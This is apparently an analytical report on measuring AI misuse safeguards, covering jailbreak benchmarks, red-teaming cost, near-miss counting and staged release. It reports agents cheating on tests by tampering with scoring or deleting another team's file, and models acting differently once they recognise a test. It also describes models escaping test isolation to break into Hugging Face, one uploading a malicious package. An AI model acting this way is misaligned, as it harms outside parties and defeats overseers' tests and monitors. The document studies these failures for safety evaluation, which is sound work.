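| Test sets | Share of harmful requests blocked and harmless ones answered | Hours to days | Ordering, for the kinds of request tested | Real requests resemble the test, and the model behaves as it did in the test |
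| Expert testing | Hours or money that skilled testers need to get through | Days to months | Sufficiency, if it depends on attackers giving up sooner | Real attackers are no better equipped, and the effort puts them off |
| Real attempts | Attempts caught, and how fast staff respond | Weeks | Size, if more gets through than predicted | The developer can estimate how many attempts it missed |
| Near misses | Attempts that got past some safeguards but did no harm | Weeks to months | Ordering | A known share of near misses leads to harm, and the share is the same under both tiers |
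| Harm | Incidents and their severity | Months for common harms, centuries for catastrophes | All three | None, though a size claim still needs an estimate of *b* |

At every stage before harm, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If 5% of dangerous requests never reach a filter, the filter cannot stop more than 95% of them, and the developer can immediately drop any claim that it stops 99%. If every request reaches the filter, the developer still has to find out whether the filter detects the dangerous ones.

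A daily count of unfiltered conversations takes little effort and can catch periods when a safeguard isn't running, like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filtering.

### Test scores

A filter that blocked everything would stop every harmful request, so a good test set also includes harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both kinds of request. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaking techniques.

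The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. For biological weapons, the company has attacked 54 models with jailbreaks and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, so Astra resisted these particular attacks better.

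It is harder to say what such a rate means for real attackers. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If every message had the same chance of success, someone who sent 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, but only 26% succeeded. Some of the others may have stopped early, but the successful ones averaged 133 breaks, probably because people who find a method that works keep using it. The break rate therefore depends heavily on who is attacking.

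The tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat, which matters for tiers meant to contain models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

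Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so one model's result may be a poor guide to another model from the same company. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

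These gaps are large enough to rank most of the models on Gray Swan's scenarios, but the ranking may differ on other scenarios. The blogger peralice ran both Claude models on a benchmark still in development (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about three times as often, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's tests.

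Part of the difference may come from models recognising that they are in a test. In one scenario, peralice added a line telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model cheats less when it thinks it is being tested, a falling cheating rate may mean only that the model has become better at recognising tests.

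Models sometimes recognize tests without a hint. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found and decoded the answers online. AISI searched more than 2,700 of its own test transcripts and found no model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

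This problem mostly affects safeguards inside the model, such as trained refusals and honest behaviour. A separate filter that only labels text has fewer ways to behave differently in a test, so its scores are easier to trust.

### How much work an attacker needs

A success rate per attempt doesn't show how long a determined attacker would keep trying. Testers can measure the effort required more directly by recording how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak. In its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier system in 10 minutes. The later system required a new attack and over seven hours, or about 40 times as much effort.

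That is an improvement, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. So no developer of those systems could have argued that its safeguards were sufficient because nobody would get past them.

Progress was also uneven. AISI often found safeguards much easier to break outside biology, and some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. A company that uses one tier name for both biological and cyber protections may therefore be describing two very different levels of protection. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so developers have to develop stronger safeguards separately from more capable models.

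Effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers, who treated all four alike, got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two failures show only that the testers' effort was not enough, but a break that costs less than $300 is conclusive evidence against any tier that relies on attackers being unable to afford more.

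To use results like these, a developer has to decide beforehand what would count as failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against which attackers, and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming and results on test sets, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
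4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and let others criticise the justification.

The first step is the most important, and the Institute's example of it is too loosely worded. It requires safeguards to "prevent users from being able to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks". Read literally, this requirement fails if a single user succeeds, and the Institute's testers have got past safeguards every time. A more useful requirement would name the amount of effort that safeguards must withstand, such as a month of work by someone without specialist training, so that a test could show whether they meet it.

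### From testers' effort to a yearly risk

Someone still has to work out how much effort is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to turn testers' effort into an estimate of yearly risk. They imagine a developer who is worried about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The method goes as follows:

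1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil the requests, and the developer records how many each person has completed after a given time. Partly helpful answers earn partial credit.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Nobody loses an account during the main test, but whenever the developer would have banned a tester, it adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban.
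4. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time.
5. The developer calculates how many attackers would now give up before they succeed.

If *a* people try each year and a success does damage *D*, the yearly risk is *aD* multiplied by the average chance of success. The safeguards lower that chance by using up the attackers' time. Suppose someone with an unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

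*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

where *p* is the chance of success. The model's contribution to the risk is the result minus the risk if nobody had released the model.

For example, suppose 100 novices try each year. Half give up after 30 days and half after 90. Each day of useful work with the model adds 0.1 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and without any model, one would succeed on average.

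| Safeguards | Useful days, out of 30 and 90 | Expected successes a year | Successes the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 and 90 | 6 | 5 |
| One day of evasion at the start | 29 and 89 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Two days of evasion for each useful day | 10 and 30 | 2 | 1 |

AISI's expert needed seven hours, or about one working day. If a novice could do the same and then keep using the jailbreak, the safeguards would remove only 2% of the added risk in this example, despite the 40-fold increase in effort. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts, so the real effect is probably larger. But the safeguards remove 80% of the added risk only if attackers have to keep working to get past them. Whether they do depends on how fast the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks and bans accounts, which a test that stops at the first success does not measure.

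Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, and want testers to look also for jailbreaks that others have published or sold. If the forecast risk is about to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with illustrative settings, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, because novices needed time to finish their projects. The method suits slow biological projects better than many cyberattacks, because a month would be too slow a response to an attack that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

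They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They assume that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a well-known jailbreak might attract more people, and that the AI model helps attackers only by saving them time. They accept that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing values that overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms.

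Experts would also have to supply most of the inputs, and their estimates of catastrophic risk vary enormously. Some of that disagreement cancels out when a developer compares two tiers on the same model, because *a* and *D* are the same for both. The method therefore tests an ordering claim better than a sufficiency claim, which needs the total.

### Counting attempts and near misses

After release, a developer can observe real attackers as well as testers. Suppose one tier lets through 500 near misses a year and a higher tier lets through 250. The time needed to tell them apart, using the same formula as for harm, is 6.2 × 750 / 250² = 0.074 years, or about 27 days. If one near miss in 500 leads to harm, roughly the ratio of accidents to red signals passed on British railways, the tiers allow 1 and 0.5 harmful incidents a year. Telling them apart by harmful incidents would take 37 years.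 Both comparisons need about 56 events, but near misses happen 500 times as often.

This shortcut works only if near misses are about equally dangerous under both tiers. Suppose the higher tier mostly stops careless attackers, and the more skilled ones who remain do harm once in 200 near misses. The higher tier would then allow 1.25 harmful incidents a year, compared with 1 under the lower tier, even though it halved the number of near misses. Counting near misses ranks these two tiers correctly only if each near miss is less than twice as dangerous under the higher tier as under the lower.

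A safeguard can change the mix in this way. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles and told them, in increasingly severe terms, to solve the puzzles legitimately. The harshest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the test. That is arguably worse, so someone who looked only at the totals would overstate the improvement.

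Grading near misses by severity would let a developer check whether a higher tier had reduced serious jailbreaks or only trivial ones. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale that companies could use for this. It is based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, and it resembles the scale security teams use for software flaws.

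Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts, but this collection can't supply the missing ratio between near misses and harm. An AI classifier rated 121 of the reports, or one in 30, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance. The true share of severe incidents is probably much lower than one in 30, but the posts don't show how much lower.

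Developers' own counts have the same weakness, because they include only detected attempts. Earlier audits of AI hacking tests found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited every run individually and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions. The audits covered different models and tasks, so they do not show how much the earlier ones missed, but the hundredfold range is a reason to distrust any single count.

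Published enforcement figures are hard to interpret for this reason. OpenAI sent 947 reports about suspected child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Misuse may not have risen 79-fold, because over the same period the company gained users, allowed image uploads in more products and expanded its capacity to review cases. OpenAI also announced in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. Readers cannot tell whether that number reflects excellent monitoring or a great deal of misuse without an estimate of how many networks the company missed.

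Developers sometimes catch an attacker only after the attack has partly succeeded. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had broken into a few of its targets. Counting banned accounts would make this look like a success for the safeguards, so developers should also publish how far attackers got before anyone noticed.

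Better monitoring can make a tier with fewer near misses appear to have more. If there are 500 near misses under the lower tier and staff detect 30% of them, they count 150. If there are 250 under the higher tier and staff detect 80%, they count 200.

A developer can correct for this by estimating the share of attempts it detects. Staff could hide 100 staged attempts in ordinary traffic and see how many the monitors catch. Another method, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two independent lists. Suppose the monitors find 200 people misusing a model, outside investigators find 50, and 20 people are on both lists. The monitors found 20 of the investigators' 50, or 40%. If those 200 people are also 40% of the total, the total is about 500. Skilled attackers who avoid both kinds of detection would make the true total higher. Both methods leave some uncertainty, but either is better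 than assuming that the monitors catch every attempt.

### When a substitute for harm is valid

Medical researchers have studied for decades when one measurement can stand in for another. They call the stand-in a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome that matters. In addition, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve our prediction of the outcome. If *H* is harm, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the safeguard tier, this last condition is:

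P(*H* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*H* | *S*)

Near misses fail this condition in the example where the attackers who remain under the higher tier are more skilled. There, 250 near misses would imply 0.5 harmful incidents under the lower tier but 1.25 under the higher one, so we cannot predict the harm without knowing the tier. A correlation between near misses and harm within one tier is not enough, as the CAST trial showed with heart drugs.

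Checking Prentice's condition requires harm data under both tiers, which nobody will have for catastrophes. A developer could check it for common harms such as fraud by comparing the losses that follow a given number of near misses under each tier. If the relationship between near misses and losses changed with the tier, the developer would have little reason to trust such a relationship for biological weapons. An unchanged relationship would only mildly support relying on it there, because fraudsters and weapon makers differ in skill, persistence and number.

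Drug regulators sometimes act before they know whether a surrogate is valid. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated approval programme for serious diseases. The FDA can use it to approve a drug that improves a surrogate, such as tumour size, if the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

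The results have been mixed. In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported on 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA based some of the conversions on another surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grew.

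Confirmation also often comes late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had missed a planned completion date. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

These surrogates had far more research behind them than near misses with AI models do, yet fewer than half of the cancer approvals led to a demonstrated benefit within the period studied. A developer should therefore expect some of its own surrogates to fail. It could find out which ones fail for fraud and small break-ins within months, because enough harm occurs to run the equivalent of a confirmatory trial. No such trial is possible for a tier meant to prevent engineered pandemics. Test scores and near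 misses can show that a claim about that tier is wrong, but the link between near misses and pandemics will remain an assumption.

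## Using a tier provisionally and revising it

A developer that cannot check the link between its measurements and catastrophes still has to decide whether to use a tier. It can require the safeguards now, write down what evidence would show they are inadequate, and change them if that evidence appears.

### What a 30% chance is worth

A tier can be worth requiring even if it probably does nothing. Suppose a model poses a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and a tier has a 30% chance of halving that risk and a 70% chance of doing nothing. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1% = 0.15 percentage points a year, so it is worth spending up to 0.15% of the possible loss on the tier each year. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, that is $150 million a year.

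The same 30% confidence that the tier works is far too low to justify a release that depends on it. Suppose people would tolerate a yearly risk of 0.6%. The expected risk with the tier in place is 0.85%, because the tier probably doesn't work, which would leave the risk at 1%. The developer would have to be 80% sure that the tier works to bring the expected risk down to 0.6%.

OpenAI made the less demanding kind of decision in August 2026. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. From August 7 it required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and it held back much of the work on the model until the computers involved met stricter security rules. It did not conclude that Astra was Critical until September 1. If Astra had proved less capable, the company would have lost some weeks of work.

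Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) apply similar reasoning to regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but argue that regulators who demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks. They compare AI with tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These rules are useful even if AI turns out to be safer than expected, because regulators would find that out sooner.

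A safeguard tier costs more to comply with than an incident-reporting requirement, so this argument supports it less strongly. Opponents can argue that the costs are certain while the benefits are speculative, and that a rule is hard to remove once companies have hired staff and bought equipment to comply with it. Large companies may even come to support a rule that smaller rivals can't afford. And if every developer has to use the same tier, there are no developers without it to serve as a comparison.

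Lock-in can reverse the result of the calculation. Suppose the tier costs 0.2% of the possible loss each year and its expected benefit is 0.15%. A permanent rule would then have an expected loss of 0.05% a year, or 0.5% over ten years. But if one year of use would show whether the tier works, and the regulator would keep it only if it did, the rule would have an expected loss of 0.05% in the first year and a 30% chance of gaining 0.3% in each of the next nine, for an expected gain of 0.76% over the ten years. A regulator that could not later repeal a tier should therefore ask for more evidence before adopting it.

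A year of using a tier can show that part of it doesn't work, but not that it prevents catastrophes. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as models improve. This is sensible but incomplete, because a regulator that can only strengthen rules can still be locked into ones that don't work.

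### Rules that let a tier fail

To learn from a provisional tier, a developer has to say beforehand what it expects, precisely enough that a result could prove it wrong.

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, has a systematic way to do this. It uses safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement and a limit to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement breaches the limit, the claim is false as written, even if nobody has been hurt, and the engineers have to fix the vehicle or change the claim. An AI developer could write indicators like these:

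| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor watches every test in which a model uses tools | Test runs without a monitor | Any run |
| Models under test cannot reach the internet | Unauthorised connections | Any connection |
| Staff stop dangerous activity quickly | Time from an alert until staff clear it or pause the activity | More than 30 minutes |
| Novices need at least a month to get past the filters | Shortest time a novice tester needs | Less than a month |

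If a claim allows for a few failures, the limit for withdrawing it has to leave room for chance. Suppose a developer predicts one serious jailbreak a year and will withdraw the claim if there are three or more. If the prediction is right, the developer will withdraw the claim by mistake in about 8% of years. If the true rate is five a year, it will withdraw the claim in about 88% of years. A limit of two would catch more bad tiers but also reject more good ones. The developer should set the limit before the results arrive, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one the tier has met.

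A tier also needs an expiry date. Most companies have review dates instead. OpenAI, for example, has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting legal requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company reassesses the framework at least once a year and considers at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. With a review date, the old conclusion stays in force if the review is late or superficial. An expiry date would end permission to run the model at its current scale unless someone renewed the argument for it. Expiry is most useful for permissions, because if safeguards expired, a company could remove them by missing a deadline.

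The policy should also specify what kinds of finding can change a tier. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows changes in response to a competitor's release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". A competitor's release may change how much good a safeguard does, since attackers can switch models, but it is not evidence that the safeguard works better or worse. The company should label a revision made for this reason as a change in how much risk it accepts.

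Someone outside the company should help decide whether a limit has been breached. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors like these could do more if OpenAI gave them written predictions to check. Without such predictions, OpenAI can respond to a reported weakness by saying it never ruled that weakness out.

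### How much confidence safe operation adds

Developers can also release a model in stages, first to a few users and then to more, on the theory that each stage without trouble justifies the next. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much confidence each such stage adds.

Let *c* be the developer's initial confidence that a safeguard is sound, meaning that it never fails. If it is flawed, let it fail in a share *q* of trials. After *n* harmless trials, the developer's confidence should be:

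*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ)

Suppose the developer starts out 90% sure, and a flawed safeguard would fail once in 1,000 trials. A flawed safeguard has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, so confidence rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 96%. Most of that 96% was there at the start:

| Confidence before the trials | Confidence after 1,000 harmless trials |
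|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

The trials multiply the odds that the safeguard is sound by 2.7 in every row, but someone who began as a sceptic should still doubt it.

The answer also depends on *q*. If a flawed safeguard would fail only once in 10,000 trials, the same record raises 90% confidence to just 91%. Nobody knows *q* for a flaw they haven't found, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessors state only what they can defend, here the 90%, and then use whichever *q* gives the highest chance of failure on the next trial. As in Bishop's formula for software faults, the worst case is a flaw of intermediate frequency, here one that causes about one failure in *n* trials. In the example, the chance of failure on the next trial is at most about 1 in 25,000, or 1 in 3,600 for an assessor who started at 50%.

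Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out what this means for staged release in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They had self-driving cars in mind, which nobody can prove safe enough before many of them are on the road. They showed that starting small and expanding after safe operation is a sound approach under the right conditions, and calculated how much confidence it can give. Applying the same reasoning to a safeguard with a 90% prior and 1,000 harmless trials gives these worst-case figures:

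| Further trials | Chance of no failure in any of them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 97.4% |
| 10,000 | at least 92.7% |
| Unlimited | at least 90% |

Before the first trial, the guaranteed figure is 90% in every row. A clean record therefore justifies a next stage of similar size much better than a jump to millions of users. It does not raise the guarantee for unlimited use, because the flaw may be too rare to have appeared yet.

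All of this depends on Thomas's conditions for learning from past operation, including that future trials resemble past ones. AI developers will often violate that condition. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. These testers are presumably less likely to attack anyone than the general public, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would hold up against criminals.

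The prior can also be unreasonable. Nobody should be 90% sure that a filter never fails when AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. Assessors can define "sound" to mean that the filter fails very rarely, but this weakens the guarantee. Or they can apply the method to simpler claims, such as that a test computer has no route to the internet, though people can be confident and wrong about those too.

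### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet, and tested and validated that isolation. The models got out anyway through previously unknown flaws in a service that let them install software. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

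OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, covered many training runs and most internal coding work but were not running on these tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

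Avoiding that mistake would not have required outcome data. The Decoder points out that independent tests, including AISI's, had already shown that leading models without their safeguards could find and exploit flaws in real software.

The incident also exposed a gap in the tiers. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. A model of about that size caused real harm during development, in the kind of test OpenAI uses to assign models to tiers.

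An internal OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another warning, an alert from a security monitoring tool on June 27. After an outage in early July, security staff closed one route and rebuilt the affected service. The people leading that response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen, and the tests resumed. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own models were responsible.

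About six weeks before the break-in, an indicator like "any unauthorised connection" would have invalidated the claim that the models were isolated. Whether that would have stopped the tests depends on whether anyone had the duty to act on it. OpenAI now plans clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company had since used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The alert would also have helped only if staff had responded to it better than they did to the earlier ones.

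### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It now requires monitoring for all such training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

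This is a good example of revising a safeguard in response to evidence. OpenAI saw a model cause harm at a level where it had not thought full monitoring necessary, so it extended the monitoring requirement to that level.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the new monitoring as taking up a fifth of a computing cluster and as a "severe efficiency tax" that will make it harder for new companies to build leading models. OpenAI's narrower estimate is that the overhead is roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though it varies a lot between workloads. That is still a lot of computing for a safeguard whose effect on catastrophic risk nobody has measured. If OpenAI records what the monitors catch and miss, it may learn whether a version that uses less computing would be enough.

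As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework, and the latest version is still from April 2025. On September 28, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its practices for safe training, which may or may not be the same document. Its *Safety* news page for October 7 to November 9 lists no new framework. On November 18, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to deployment.

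OpenAI changed its practices within weeks but left the written tiers unchanged for at least several months. In an emergency, it is right to change practices first. But until the framework includes the new practices, outsiders can't easily tell which of them the company has committed to keeping even when they become inconvenient.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had similar trouble in the same months. Between July 30 and September 9, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their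 surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

Better isolation software would have helped OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier. Anthropic's models had a connection that was already open, so Anthropic would have benefited more from checking the connections before each test. Both companies were wrong about which protections were in force. Checking whether a safeguard is running, the easiest of the staged metrics, would have revealed the missing monitors at OpenAI and the open connection at Anthropic.

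The incidents also show why "the model thought it was a simulation" is only a partial excuse. Developers run these tests to predict what a model will do outside them. If a model ignores signs that a target is real, a safeguard that depends on the model recognising real targets is weaker than it looked.

### What one incident can teach

A developer can learn a great deal from a single incident, even though it gives a very poor estimate of how often such incidents happen. One incident in a year is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from one in 40 years to more than five a year.

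It can refute a claim that something cannot happen, such as the claim that models under test cannot reach the internet.

A single escape can also change which of two estimates is more likely. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its models will escape a test about once in 100 years, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the real rate is once a year. If there is an escape in the first year, the probability of the higher rate should rise from 10% to about 88%. The developer would still have only a rough idea of the rate, but it would know enough to stop relying on the lower estimate.

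Investigators can learn about causes from the details of an incident. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other through an improvised message board. This one incident included enough separate runs to support the comparison. The result strongly suggests that impossible tasks pushed the models towards riskier behaviour, and OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken.

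A developer can then replay the situation many times under different safeguards. When OpenAI did this, it found that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. This is evidence of how much the safeguards reduce the chance of an attack, but only in this situation. To estimate the yearly risk, OpenAI would also need to know how often models face nearly impossible tasks with tools, poor isolation and no monitor.

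Replays become less informative as developers train against them. OpenAI used the incident to design the test in which Astra made no attacks on the surrounding systems. But OpenAI had also focused its training on the behaviours that led to the incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid this mistake without becoming safer in general. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. A fairer test would use situations that the model's trainers have not seen, and testers would write down the expected result before running it.
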